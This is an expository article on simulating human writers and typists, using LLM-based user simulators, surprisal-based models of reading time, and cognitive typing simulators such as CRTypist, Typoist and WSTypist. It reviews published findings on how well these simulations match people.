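# Simulating human writing and typing with large language models

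## What simulating a writer involves

A simulated writer is a computer program that stands in for a person who types, composes or edits text. Some of these programs imitate how a person's hands and eyes move while typing. Others imitate the sentences the person would produce, usually now with a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Someone typing "problem" on a phone might see the whole word in a strip above the keys after four letters, and can then tap it or type the last three letters. The tap replaces three key presses with one, but it requires looking away from the keys, reading the strip and moving a thumb up to it. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (Li and Feit, 2026) puts the effort of picking a suggestion at up to three ordinary key presses, so the tap may save nothing. People check the strip much more often than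 they pick from it, and sometimes the word they want isn't there.

That one word involves several layers of behaviour. The writer has to find the word and its spelling, which people seem to retrieve a syllable at a time. The thumb has to hit the keys, and sometimes hits the wrong one. After every letter, the writer chooses again between typing the next one and tapping a suggestion. The writer may also revise, either by noticing "porblem" and backing up or by deciding a line later that "difficulty" was better. The last layer is the finished text, which reads the same however the word was entered. A program can get one layer right and another badly wrong. One that types at human speed, with human errors, but never checks the suggestions is no help to someone designing them.

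Keyboard designers have perhaps the most practical reason to simulate writers. Because typing is a habit, people may need hours, over many sessions, to get used to a new design, so a fair test is slow. Recording where they look is expensive, and customers who receive a half-finished keyboard may abandon it. Li and Feit built a simulated typist, WSTypist, to try out designs before testing them on people or releasing them. Developers of AI assistants have a related need for simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that LLMs do worse over a long conversation than on a single request, and testing a long conversation requires someone to play the user.

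Researchers who study people mostly hope that simulating them will save time and money. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, acknowledge that simulated participants could make research drastically cheaper if they lead to the same findings. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, write that researchers are also drawn to simulated respondents because they do not tire of long questionnaires and can stand in for people who are hard to recruit.

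### How a language model produces text

An LLM writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a model typically has a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. For example, after "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

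How to pick is a separate decision. Always taking the most probable token gives dull text, and the same text every time. Drawing strictly in proportion to the probabilities has the opposite fault: each odd token is unlikely, but there are so many odd tokens that one soon turns up and derails the sentence. Most systems therefore reshape the probabilities before drawing, with a setting called temperature, written τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

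$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of τ = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged, and in Barolo's example "participants" is 2.7 times as likely as "students". The ratio rises to 7.1 at τ = 0.5 and falls to 1.6 at τ = 2. Some models, including GPT-5, no longer let the user set the temperature.

Raising the temperature makes a model's outputs vary more, but the variation is random and does not reflect how particular people differ. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared LLM predictions with real people's survey answers and found that a higher temperature did not improve how well the predictions distinguished one person from another.

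The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and adjust it at each step to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given an instruction, it may well write more text of the same sort instead of carrying the instruction out. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on requests paired with good responses (about 13,000 of them for InstructGPT, an early example). Developers then usually adjust the model again toward the responses that human raters prefer. Barolo points out that the ratings reward agreeableness, so the model tends to go along with whatever the user says. This makes it harder to imitate a member of the public, who may be curt or bored or may disagree.

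Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, which is any further training on a chosen set of examples. The examples could also be one author's emails or a thousand people's answers to a questionnaire. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, whereas a persona prompt, such as "you are a busy manager", only adds words before the text, which shifts the probabilities of what follows. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that a prompt is therefore best understood as a request to compute which words are likeliest to come next, not as a question put to somebody with opinions. As a result, changes of wording that a human participant would hardly notice can change the answer.

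### What finished text leaves out

Nearly all the text that LLMs learn from is finished. A web page doesn't show where its author paused or which openings the author discarded. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) complained early on, in *PEER*, that developers trained language models to produce only the end result of writing, largely because edit histories are hard to get from a crawl of the web. They turned to Wikipedia, which keeps every saved version of every article along with the editors' comments. This only partly solves the problem, because a saved version doesn't record pauses or words that the editor typed and deleted before saving. Schick and colleagues also removed edits that somebody later reverted, which is a sensible way to filter out vandalism but also discards some rejected wordings.

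Asked to improve a draft, an LLM will write out a new one, whereas people mostly go back, insert a phrase, delete another and carry on. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) built a small language model that works more like this, with actions for inserting a token, moving the cursor, deleting and stopping. The model moves backward and fills gaps that it left earlier. But Diab had no human keystrokes to train it on, so a program invented a possible order of edits for each text. To teach deletion, the program inserted a wrong token about one time in twenty and removed it immediately. Diab states explicitly that these settings do not aim to resemble human writing. The model edits efficiently, but its deletions are not evidence of how people revise.

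Records of the real writing process exist, but researchers have to collect them. *ScholaWrite* (2025) logged scholars' keystrokes over months, up to the published papers. Such collections are tiny compared with the web, so LLMs learn about the writing process, as opposed to the finished text, mostly second-hand.

### Three ways to use a language model as a writer

The simplest method is to tell an LLM to act as a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to simulate users when training assistants. The basic version needs no human data, only a prompt with lines such as "You are role-playing as a human USER" and an instruction not to be too detailed. More careful versions start with a real user's message or add a description of a particular kind of person. Gröner and Chiou used this kind of role-play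 to have an LLM edit summaries for a given audience. Some researchers also paste in a real person's interviews and past survey answers to make what they call a digital twin.

Another method is to fine-tune the LLM on records of what people did. To simulate chatbot users, the model can be trained on logs of real conversations to produce the user's turns instead of the assistant's. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced one such model, UserLM-8b, and found that assistants prompted to play users did poorly by comparison. It also found that assistants performed worse when talking to the more realistic user, which suggests that tests with role-played users had overstated how well assistants perform. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, fine-tuned simulators often match human behaviour better than prompted ones but are harder to adapt to a new sort of user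 or a new assistant. Adapting them takes new data and another training run, whereas a prompt can be rewritten in a minute.

An LLM can also be one part of a larger simulation, in which other parts represent what a person perceives, remembers and intends. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues for such hybrids on the grounds that LLMs alone lack realistic limits of memory and attention. In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) built one that simulates people using desktop software, with separate modules for perception, memory, the user's state, intentions and the choice of action. Because the modules are separate, a researcher can change one memory and trace how the behaviour changes, which is an advantage over a single long prompt. The paper's six demonstrations of such edits show that the parts connect as designed, but only human data can show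 whether a person with the altered memory would behave the same way.

These all differ from cognitive simulations that contain no language model, such as WSTypist. Its behaviour comes from trial-and-error training under limits on vision, memory and finger control, and Li and Feit mention LLM-based language processing only as something to add later.

### Measuring how far apart two texts are

Researchers usually compare a simulated writer with a real one by measuring how much their texts differ. One such measure, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

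"methad" → "method": one substitution, so the distance is 1.

The choice of unit changes the result. Li and Feit count characters and divide by the length of the longer string, which gives this error a distance of 1/6, or about 0.17. Gröner and Chiou count tokens and treat the result as a rough measure of an editor's effort. It is rough because the distance depends only on the two texts, not on the edits made in between. For example, an editor who deletes a paragraph, thinks it over, and retypes it exactly gets a distance of zero despite the effort.

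BERTScore measures how close two texts are in meaning. A neural network turns each token in both texts into a list of numbers that reflects the token's sense in context. For each token, the software finds the nearest match in the other text. It then averages these similarities in each direction and combines the two averages into one score, which is 1 for identical texts. "The difficulty made us late" and "we were late because of the problem" have a large Levenshtein distance but should have a fairly high BERTScore. Neither measure captures whether a text suits its readers. In Gröner and Chiou's human data, BERTScore correlated at only 0.37 with people's own ratings of how appropriate the draft was.

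### Four standards of success

In the phone-typing data that Li and Feit use, people picked a suggestion for 18% of words on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If a program simulated a few hundred typists who each picked a suggestion for exactly 18% of words, it would match the average, which is the weakest standard. To match the spread as well, some simulated typists must rarely pick suggestions and others must pick them often, in the right proportions. To match individuals, the simulated typists who pick suggestions often must also correspond to the real people who do. Ahn and colleagues offer a simple way to see the difference. Shuffling the predictions among the participants preserves the average and the spread but removes the individual matches.

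Most research that uses LLMs in place of people tests only the average. Ahn and colleagues examined 52 such empirical papers and found that 35 tested nothing beyond the average, 11 tested the spread, and 6 compared predictions with particular people's answers across several questions. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 social simulations and found much the same. Where those studies did test the spread, the LLMs usually varied less than people do.

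Even a test on individuals can mislead, because on many questions most people give similar answers, so a guess near the average is seldom far off. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites a set of digital twins that were 87.7% as accurate as people are at reproducing their own earlier answers. On new questions, however, the correlation between twins' answers and those of the people they modeled was only about 0.20. Ahn and colleagues tested the simplest such guess, the average of the other participants' answers, and it beat the LLM in all four of their datasets.

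A model can also improve by one standard without improving by another. In one of those datasets, fine-tuning widened the spread of the predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but made the model worse at predicting how particular people differ from the average. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that better accuracy about individuals did not reliably bring the simulated population closer to the real one.

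Researchers usually need a simulation to lead to the same conclusion as a human study would. This is the most demanding of the four standards, because even small errors can change the conclusion if they differ between conditions. Suppose a simulation comparing two keyboards overstates typing speed by one word per minute on the new keyboard and understates it by one on the old. The average error is zero, but the estimated advantage of the new keyboard is two words per minute too high, which might be the whole effect. In general, when Z marks the condition and ε is the simulation's error, the estimated difference is off by Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z), so the bias depends on how the errors vary with the condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate biased by roughly 30%, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only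 about 40% of the time.

Hullman and colleagues call it "coarse" to check whether a simulated effect matches the human one in direction and significance. The largest such check covered 156 published experiments, and LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulation that finds an effect nearly everywhere will agree with most published findings but is little help in deciding which new ideas are false. When Gröner and Chiou ran the same kind of comparison on writing, their simulation and human study led to opposite conclusions. Hullman and colleagues still see a place for unadjusted simulations in exploratory work, such as spotting a confusing task or choosing which design to try on people, but not in confirming a hypothesis.

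## Word probabilities as a model of human language processing

People read a word faster when they expect it from the context. An LLM also gives higher probabilities to words that suit the context, so researchers have asked whether its probabilities match people's expectations word by word. If so, an LLM is a model of one part of how people process language, as well as a source of plausible text. The best-developed tests measure reading, because an eye-tracker can record how long a reader spends on each word.

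### Surprisal and reading time

These tests turn each probability into a surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Halving the probability adds one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero.

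Hale proposed surprisal theory in 2001 and Levy developed it in 2008. In this theory, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. In Levy's version, the reader considers many interpretations of the sentence at once, each with its own probability. Each new word shifts these probabilities, and the size of the shift equals the word's surprisal. After "she poured the tea into a", the word "cup" shifts them very little, whereas "boot" makes the reader rethink what is happening.

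Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, used eye movements from people reading the same 12 Wikipedia-style articles in their own languages. They fitted two regressions to the time that readers spent on each word. The baseline used the length and frequency of the word and of the two words before it, since a hard word can also slow down the words that follow. The other regression added the surprisal of the same three words. Both then predicted reading times that had played no part in the fitting, and the test was the average gain in log-likelihood:

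$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\log f(y_t \mid \text{baseline and surprisal}) - \log f(y_t \mid \text{baseline})\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the observed reading time of word $t$, and $f$ is its probability density under the regression. If surprisal doesn't improve predictions beyond what length and frequency provide, Δ is about zero.

With a multilingual model, Δ was positive in all 11 languages for gaze duration, which is the time the eyes spend on a word before first leaving it. Each bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds, consistent with the 3.75 milliseconds Smith and Levy found for English in 2013. At that rate, readers would look at a word with a probability of 1/1024 about 16 to 32 milliseconds longer than one with a probability of 1/4, a difference of eight bits. The average gaze duration is less than a quarter of a second. The gain in fit was modest. Δ lay between 0.012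 and 0.040, so including surprisal raised the likelihood of the observed times by about 1% to 4% per word.

In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) found that surprisal predicted reading times better than raw probability did, using six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points. Surprisal is logarithmic, so it rises by 3.3 bits when a word's probability falls from 1/1,000 to 1/10,000, the same amount as when it falls from certainty to 1/10. If readers instead prepared likely words in advance and saved time in proportion to the probability, the drop from 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 would hardly matter, because they would have prepared for neither word.

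This is also a reason to use a language model instead of asking people. In the cloze task, the traditional way to measure predictability, people see the start of a sentence and write down the word they think comes next. Telling very unlikely words apart this way would take millions of answers per sentence. In the one dataset where Shain and colleagues had cloze answers for every word, surprisal from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, predicted reading times somewhat better than the cloze answers did.

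### Why larger models came to fit readers worse

Until about 2022, studies mostly found that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. Later studies found the reverse. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, ranging from about 125 million to 66 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used eye-tracking data and self-paced reading times, for which readers press a key to reveal each word. In every family, each step up in size made the fit worse. Shain and colleagues likewise found that GPT-2 small predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

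Oh and Schuler traced the trouble to nouns, adjectives and names. The larger models gave these words such high probabilities that the regressions predicted shorter reading times than people needed. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". An LLM easily predicts "Tupelo", but many readers never knew his birthplace or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. LLMs can also sometimes memorize a passage after a handful of exposures.

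The timing of the decline supports this explanation. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of modern size predicted reading times best after about two billion training tokens and got worse with further training. Even at that point, the models had been trained on well over ten times as much language as a 12-year-old has encountered. Another possible explanation was that the large models' training data included the test texts, many of which are online. But Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, found little overlap between five reading datasets and two training collections, and found the same decline in models trained on text that barely overlapped with the test material.

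Oh and Linzen's other proposed explanation is short-term memory. An LLM has exact access to every word in its context, while readers forget. When a passage repeats, the model gives the repeated words a probability near one, but people predict them much less well. In several studies, the fit improved when the model saw only the last few words or gave recent words more weight. However, *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that models whose memory of earlier words fades predicted reading times worse. Long-term memory therefore looks like the better-supported explanation.

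*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An n-gram model predicts a word from only the n − 1 words before it, by counting how often the sequence occurs in a large collection of text. A bigram model uses one previous word, and a trigram model uses two. Early in training, an LLM's predictions resemble those of n-gram models, and later it learns subtler patterns. Michaelov and Levy compared many stages of training in three families of models. The more closely a model's surprisal tracked bigram or trigram surprisal, the more closely it tracked reading times, and the correlation between these two measures of fit was mostly above 0.9.

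They think the reason is timing. The eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and planning that movement takes at least 100 milliseconds. The N400, a brain response that seems to mark the activation of a word's meaning, comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. The eyes may therefore have to move on before the reader has fully worked out the preceding words, guided mostly by shallow associations between neighboring words.

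Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, reached a compatible conclusion by studying the models' inner layers. An LLM passes text through a stack of layers and normally produces word probabilities only from the last, but software can also compute them from an intermediate layer by skipping the layers above it. With surprisal from these inner layers, the larger models fit human data at least as well as the smaller ones. Earlier layers tended to suit fast responses, and later layers slow ones. On one set of stories, the gain in fit to self-paced reading was 70% smaller in the last fifth of the layers than in the first fifth. For a slower task, in which people choose between two possible next words, the gain was almost twenty times larger in the last fifth than in the first. So a large model's final probabilities may be too refined to match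 eye movements, even though cruder ones from its earlier layers do.

*Probing for Reading Times* (2026) found a similar split without converting the layers into probabilities. The raw numbers in early layers predicted first fixations and gaze durations better than surprisal, but surprisal remained better for total reading time. Larger models had often seemed to predict brain recordings better, which Kuribayashi and colleagues attributed to inconsistent choices of layer. But *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that predictions of brain scans also get worse as models get larger.

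The effect of model size also seems to depend on what people are reading. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models, ranging from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same text and tested them on three eye-tracking datasets.

| What people read | Smallest model (14M) | Middle model (160M) | Largest model (1.4B) |
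|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1216 | 2506 | 2642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The numbers are gains in log-likelihood for total reading time. They grow with the amount of data, so they are comparable only within a row. For the novel, each larger model had a larger gain. For the encyclopedia passages, the largest model's gain was less than half the smallest model's.

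The n-gram explanation accounts for the results on the news reports and encyclopedia passages, but it does not easily explain those on the novel. During training, the largest model moved away from trigram statistics by the same amount on the novel as on the news reports, yet it lost only 1% to 3% of its fit on the novel, compared with 24% to 41% on the news. Zhu and colleagues suggest that genre might matter, although they had only one work of fiction. Genre is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Michaelov and Levy found the n-gram pattern in English readers of a novel.

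All of these results average over ordinary text. When a sentence is hard because of its grammar, surprisal from standard LLMs falls well short of explaining the difficulty. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) varied the distance between a subject and its verb. Distance affected reading times at the verb in ways that surprisal did not fully capture, and larger models were not consistently better. N-gram surprisal added no explanatory power at the verb, so shallow associations can't fully explain reading.

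Garden-path sentences show a larger gap. These lead the reader toward the wrong structure, as in "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) found that GPT-2 small accounted for only 7% to 19% of the human slowdown, depending on the type of sentence. After fine-tuning on garden-path sentences, the model accounted for 73% to 83% on held-out sentences. It also predicted reading times on ordinary text better, but became worse at predicting the text itself. A language model can therefore have roughly the right probabilities for garden-path sentences, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

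### Instruction tuning

The chatbots that researchers use to simulate people have usually gone through instruction tuning, which changes their word probabilities. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested how this tuning affects the fit between those probabilities and human reading times. The results were mixed. For example, both Falcon models fit better than their base versions, while the smallest LLaMA-2 model fit worse on newspaper text and better on stories.

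However, this comparison favors the tuned models. Tuning usually made them worse at predicting the texts, and among base models, worse prediction goes with a better fit to readers, so a tuned model would be expected to fit better than its base version. When Kuribayashi and colleagues compared tuned models with the trend for base models that predicted text equally well, the tuned models fit readers worse than the trend in 32 of 34 results.

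They also tried to fix the problem with prompts. One prompt explained that people are worse than language models at predicting words, and asked the model to predict the next word as a human would. The prompts that helped most reflected the idea that readers settle for a rough, good-enough analysis of a sentence, but small base models with no prompt still did better. Asking a model how hard each word would be to process worked less well than computing surprisal. Telling a model to behave like a human didn't give it a human reader's expectations, which is a reason to be cautious about persona prompts.

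The models in that study are now old, and newer evidence is scattered. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compared surprisal with people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is. Tuning lowered the correlation in most cases, but not for Llama models on some of the data. In their work on inner layers, Kuribayashi and colleagues note that earlier studies found tuning had opposite effects on how well models predict brain recordings and reading behavior. A small base model still looks like the safer choice for predicting reading times, even though it would be very poor at simulating a user in a conversation.

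### Words, tokens and characters

Eye-tracking researchers usually measure reading times for words, whereas LLMs give probabilities to tokens. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers usually add up the tokens' surprisals. This works because probabilities multiply. If the first token has a probability of 1/8 and the second, given the first, has a probability of 1/2, the pair has a probability of 1/16. The tokens' surprisals are 3 bits and 1 bit, which add up to the pair's surprisal of 4 bits.

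Spaces complicate this because in GPT-2 and many other models, a space can only come at the start of a token. After the token " man", the word could be over or could continue, as in "mankind". Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler, and separately Tiago Pimentel and Clara Meister, suggested in 2024 that a word's surprisal should include the space after it. Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, object that eye-tracking researchers traditionally count the space *before* a word as part of it. They think experiments should settle the choice.

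They would rather remove tokens from the analysis altogether. The probability of a string of characters is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that begin by spelling it out. There are too many of these sequences to add up exactly, so the software approximates the sum. A researcher can then compute the surprisal of any part of a word. On one dataset, the surprisal of the first three characters predicted which words readers would skip better than the surprisal of the whole word. This makes sense because readers can make out the start of the next word before they look at it directly.

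Chinese has no spaces between words, so the mismatch can be worse. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, 这些人才 ("these talents"), the reading data has the words 这些 and 人才, but the model's tokens are 这些人 and 才, so adding up token surprisals can't give the surprisal of either word. They merged each such case into one unit and added up the reading times, which works for total reading time but not for gaze duration. In the novel, only about half of the units had matching words and tokens without merging.

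Simulating typing raises the same difficulty, because people type one letter at a time. To adjust its speed to the predictability of the next letter, a program needs character probabilities, which most LLMs don't provide directly.

### From reading to typing

Unlike a reader, a writer often knows what is coming, so a word that is improbable given the text so far can still be one the writer planned several sentences ago. If predictability affects typing, it may do so differently from how it affects reading, such as by making the word or its spelling easier to retrieve.

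Typists generally start common words sooner and type common pairs of letters faster, and they tend to slow down at the boundaries between syllables. Researchers can measure these effects by having people type single words that they hear or see. But this task leaves out most of composition, because the experimenter chooses the word.

In free writing, a pause is harder to interpret. *TypeShift* (2021) points out that it can come from searching for a word or from concentrating harder on the task. *Keystroke dynamics as signal for shallow syntactic parsing* (2016) describes earlier work that used pauses before words to study set phrases and how much a glossary helps translators. The paper itself used typing patterns to help software find the phrases in a sentence, assuming that pauses reflect how people group words.

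A model of typing has to separate motor skill from language processing. Many Chinese typists spell out the sound of a word in Latin letters and then pick the characters from a list. *Hylog* (2026) recorded these steps separately and found that the time taken rose sharply only when the typist confirmed a choice, which involves scanning the list and checking the result. It also describes two typists, John and Jane. John seemed faster overall, but Jane pressed the keys faster, so a model fitted to overall typing speed would get both of them wrong.

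None of these results directly links typing speed to LLM surprisal, so they provide no typing equivalent of the 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit for reading. A researcher could estimate one by regressing the pause before each word on its surprisal, controlling for word frequency, letter pairs and the typist's motor speed. Without that evidence, a program that slows down for high-surprisal words is based on an assumption from research on reading.

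### Variation between continuations

People who continue the same text will write different things, and a model of human writing should reproduce that variation. The cloze task is the simplest case because each person adds a single word. In *Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing*, Giulianelli, Opedal and Cotterell (2024) found a nearly linear relationship between a word's probability under small LLMs and how often people produced it. Probability predicted these answers better than surprisal did, whereas Shain and colleagues found that surprisal was the better predictor of reading times.

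Longer texts are harder to compare because two people hardly ever write the same one. For each input, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, measured how much pairs of human texts differed in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, then did the same for pairs of texts sampled from a model. If the model's texts differ more on average than the human ones, the model varies too much for that input. The inputs were sentences to translate or simplify, story prompts and short dialogues, each with at least five human responses.

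In storytelling and dialogue, the models varied more than people did, and in translation and simplification they varied less. Changing how the software drew tokens from the probabilities made little difference. The people who wrote the dialogue responses each produced up to three and were told to avoid generic ones like "Sure", which probably made their responses more varied than ordinary replies, but the dialogue model varied even more. The result for stories is less certain because the writers posted on a public forum and could read one another's stories, which may have made the stories more alike.

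These were small models, and the ones for stories and dialogue had no instruction tuning. Tuned models seem to have the opposite problem. The review of 21 social simulations found that simulated participants usually vary less than people do. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found a related narrowing in the grammar of conversation by measuring how often a reply reuses grammatical rules from the previous turn. Base models reused rules at or near the human level, and every tuned model was above it. In all eight pairs of a tuned model and its base version, the tuned one reused more.

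Tuned models seem to share more grammar with any turn, rather than copying the sentence structure of the user's previous one. The extra overlap with the real previous turn, compared with a random turn, was smaller in tuned models than in base models. This could happen if tuning makes a model use the same common constructions everywhere.

The two findings are compatible if tuning narrows a distribution that was originally too wide for open-ended writing. Some of a base model's variation comes from continuations that nobody would write. Tuning moves probability toward the responses that raters prefer, which probably removes many of these continuations along with some that people would have written. In translation and simplification, where the 2023 models already varied too little, further narrowing would widen the gap from human variation. This explanation is an inference from studies that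 used different models and tasks. A direct test would give the same openings to human writers and to the base and tuned versions of one current model.

A model that matched the variation among people would still not match individuals, because some of that variation comes from lasting habits, such as one writer's short sentences. Imitating those habits is a separate problem.

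## Simulated typing and the choice to use word suggestions

A language model can give the probability of the next word, but a person still has to enter that word. Most programs that simulate this step are cognitive simulations without a language model.

### Adding up keystrokes

The simplest simulation adds up the times of the steps in a task. The keystroke-level model, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980, does this by giving a fixed time to each small step, such as pressing a key or making a decision. Heidi Koester and Simon Levine applied this approach to word prediction in the 1990s. Yang and Kristensson (2023), in *Imperfect Surrogate Users*, take two timings from Koester and Levine's 1994 study. Good typists with spinal cord injuries needed 0.60 seconds per key press, and people unfamiliar with word prediction needed 1.20 seconds to read the list and react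 to it.

At those speeds, picking a suggestion takes 1.80 seconds: 1.20 to read the list and 0.60 to press the key that selects the word. Typing three letters takes just as long, so a suggestion saves time only if it replaces at least four letters. If the word isn't in the list, the typist has spent the time of two key presses reading it for nothing.

The keystroke-level model assumes an expert who makes no errors, and the researcher must specify in advance what the person will do. The model cannot predict how a new keyboard might change the way people work.

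### Simulated eyes, fingers and memory

*CRTypist* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by specifying a typist's limits and goals and learning the actions through reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The reward rises with accuracy and falls with the time taken. The assumption is that practiced typists come close to the best behavior their abilities and keyboard allow, so a program trained under similar limits should type similarly. Because of this assumption, CRTypist can't represent someone who is still learning to type.

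A component called the supervisor decides every 50 milliseconds where to look and where to move the finger. It has no direct access to the screen and depends on three other components. Vision is sharp only in a small area around the point of gaze. The finger lands less accurately when it moves fast or when the eyes are elsewhere. Working memory holds a belief about what is already on the screen, and its certainty fades as $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where τ is the time since the typist last checked the text and λ sets how quickly a given typist forgets. With λ = 0.2 and time in seconds, certainty drops to 67% after two seconds. The simulated typist learned on its own to glance up at the text now and then, because an unnoticed error would lower the reward.

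Shi and colleagues compared CRTypist with 30 people typing Finnish sentences. With one finger, people averaged 27.2 words per minute and looked at the keyboard 70% of the time, while the simulation averaged 28.9 words per minute and looked at the keyboard 71% of the time. The simulation checked the text more often, 5.5 times per sentence compared with 3.9 for people.

CRTypist captured the differences between people less well. The fastest two-finger typist in a large online dataset reached 96 words per minute, while the fastest simulated one reached about 65. Among one-finger typists, average speed fell from 34.1 words per minute for teenagers to 22.2 for people in their fifties. The simulated averages fell only from 31.0 to 25.7, less than half the human decline.

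### Slips, lapses and mistakes

CRTypist's errors all came from poor aim, but people also skip letters, double them, swap them and fail to notice typos. In Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, the successor model, Typoist, covers these with three causes of error that psychologists commonly distinguish:

- A slip is a wrong movement with the right intention, such as hitting "o" instead of "p" or tapping a key twice.
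- A lapse is a failure of memory, such as leaving out a letter because the typist believes it is already there.
- A mistake is an action based on a false belief, such as reading "porblem", taking it for "problem" and moving on.

Each cause of error has its own formula. The chance of a lapse is $1 - e^{-kt}$, where t is the time since the typist last checked the text and k is the typist's forgetfulness, so it starts at zero and grows until the next check. The chance of overlooking a typo while checking is $p_0 e^{-T}$, where T is how long the check lasts and $p_0$ is the chance of missing the typo in the briefest glance. Double taps and swapped letters become more likely as the finger moves faster. The supervisor receives these probabilities along with its belief about the text, so it can learn to slow down or check more often when errors are likely. A careless typist and a careful one can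 therefore have equally error-prone fingers and differ only in how much weight they give to avoiding errors.

Typoist's parameters can represent different groups of people. The table gives percentage error rates when typists could not correct anything. Each cell has the human rate first and Typoist's second.

| Group | Extra letters | Missing letters | Wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 0.25 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 3.47 / 2.50 |
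| People with Parkinson's disease | 6.63 / 2.75 | 1.13 / 2.24 | 12.38 / 12.9 |
| Elderly people | 4.60 / 0.48 | 10.80 / 10.12 | 5.80 / 4.82 |

Typoist reproduces the most striking difference between the groups: elderly people mostly leave letters out, while the others mostly hit wrong ones. It badly underestimates how often the two groups prone to typing extra letters do so. Shi and colleagues think that people with Parkinson's double-tap far more often than the model allows. When correction was possible, Typoist fixed errors immediately 1.47 times per sentence, compared with 0.40 for the Finnish typists.

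The gap between Typoist and human typists was larger for autocorrection. In the human data, people with autocorrection switched on typed more slowly than people without it, at 32.2 words per minute against 35.7, whereas Typoist's speed hardly changed. The two groups were different people, so autocorrection may not be what slowed them. But the simulated autocorrection was also unrealistically good, because it already had the target word and repaired any word within two edits of it. A real keyboard has to guess the word, and the typist has to undo any wrong corrections.

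### The parts of WSTypist

Typoist has no word suggestions. WSTypist, which Li and Feit present as an extension of these models, adds a list of suggestions and simulates the decision whether to use it. Like CRTypist and Typoist, it contains no LLM.

WSTypist is trained on one word at a time, drawn from a list of 1,080, and is given the word at the start. At each step, the simulated keyboard shows two suggested words next to a copy of the letters typed so far. Li and Feit's software finds words that begin with those letters and ranks them by length and frequency. Unlike a real keyboard, it doesn't take the preceding words into account. Li and Feit didn't use a language model for the suggestions either, because they found existing ones too slow for the many rounds of training.

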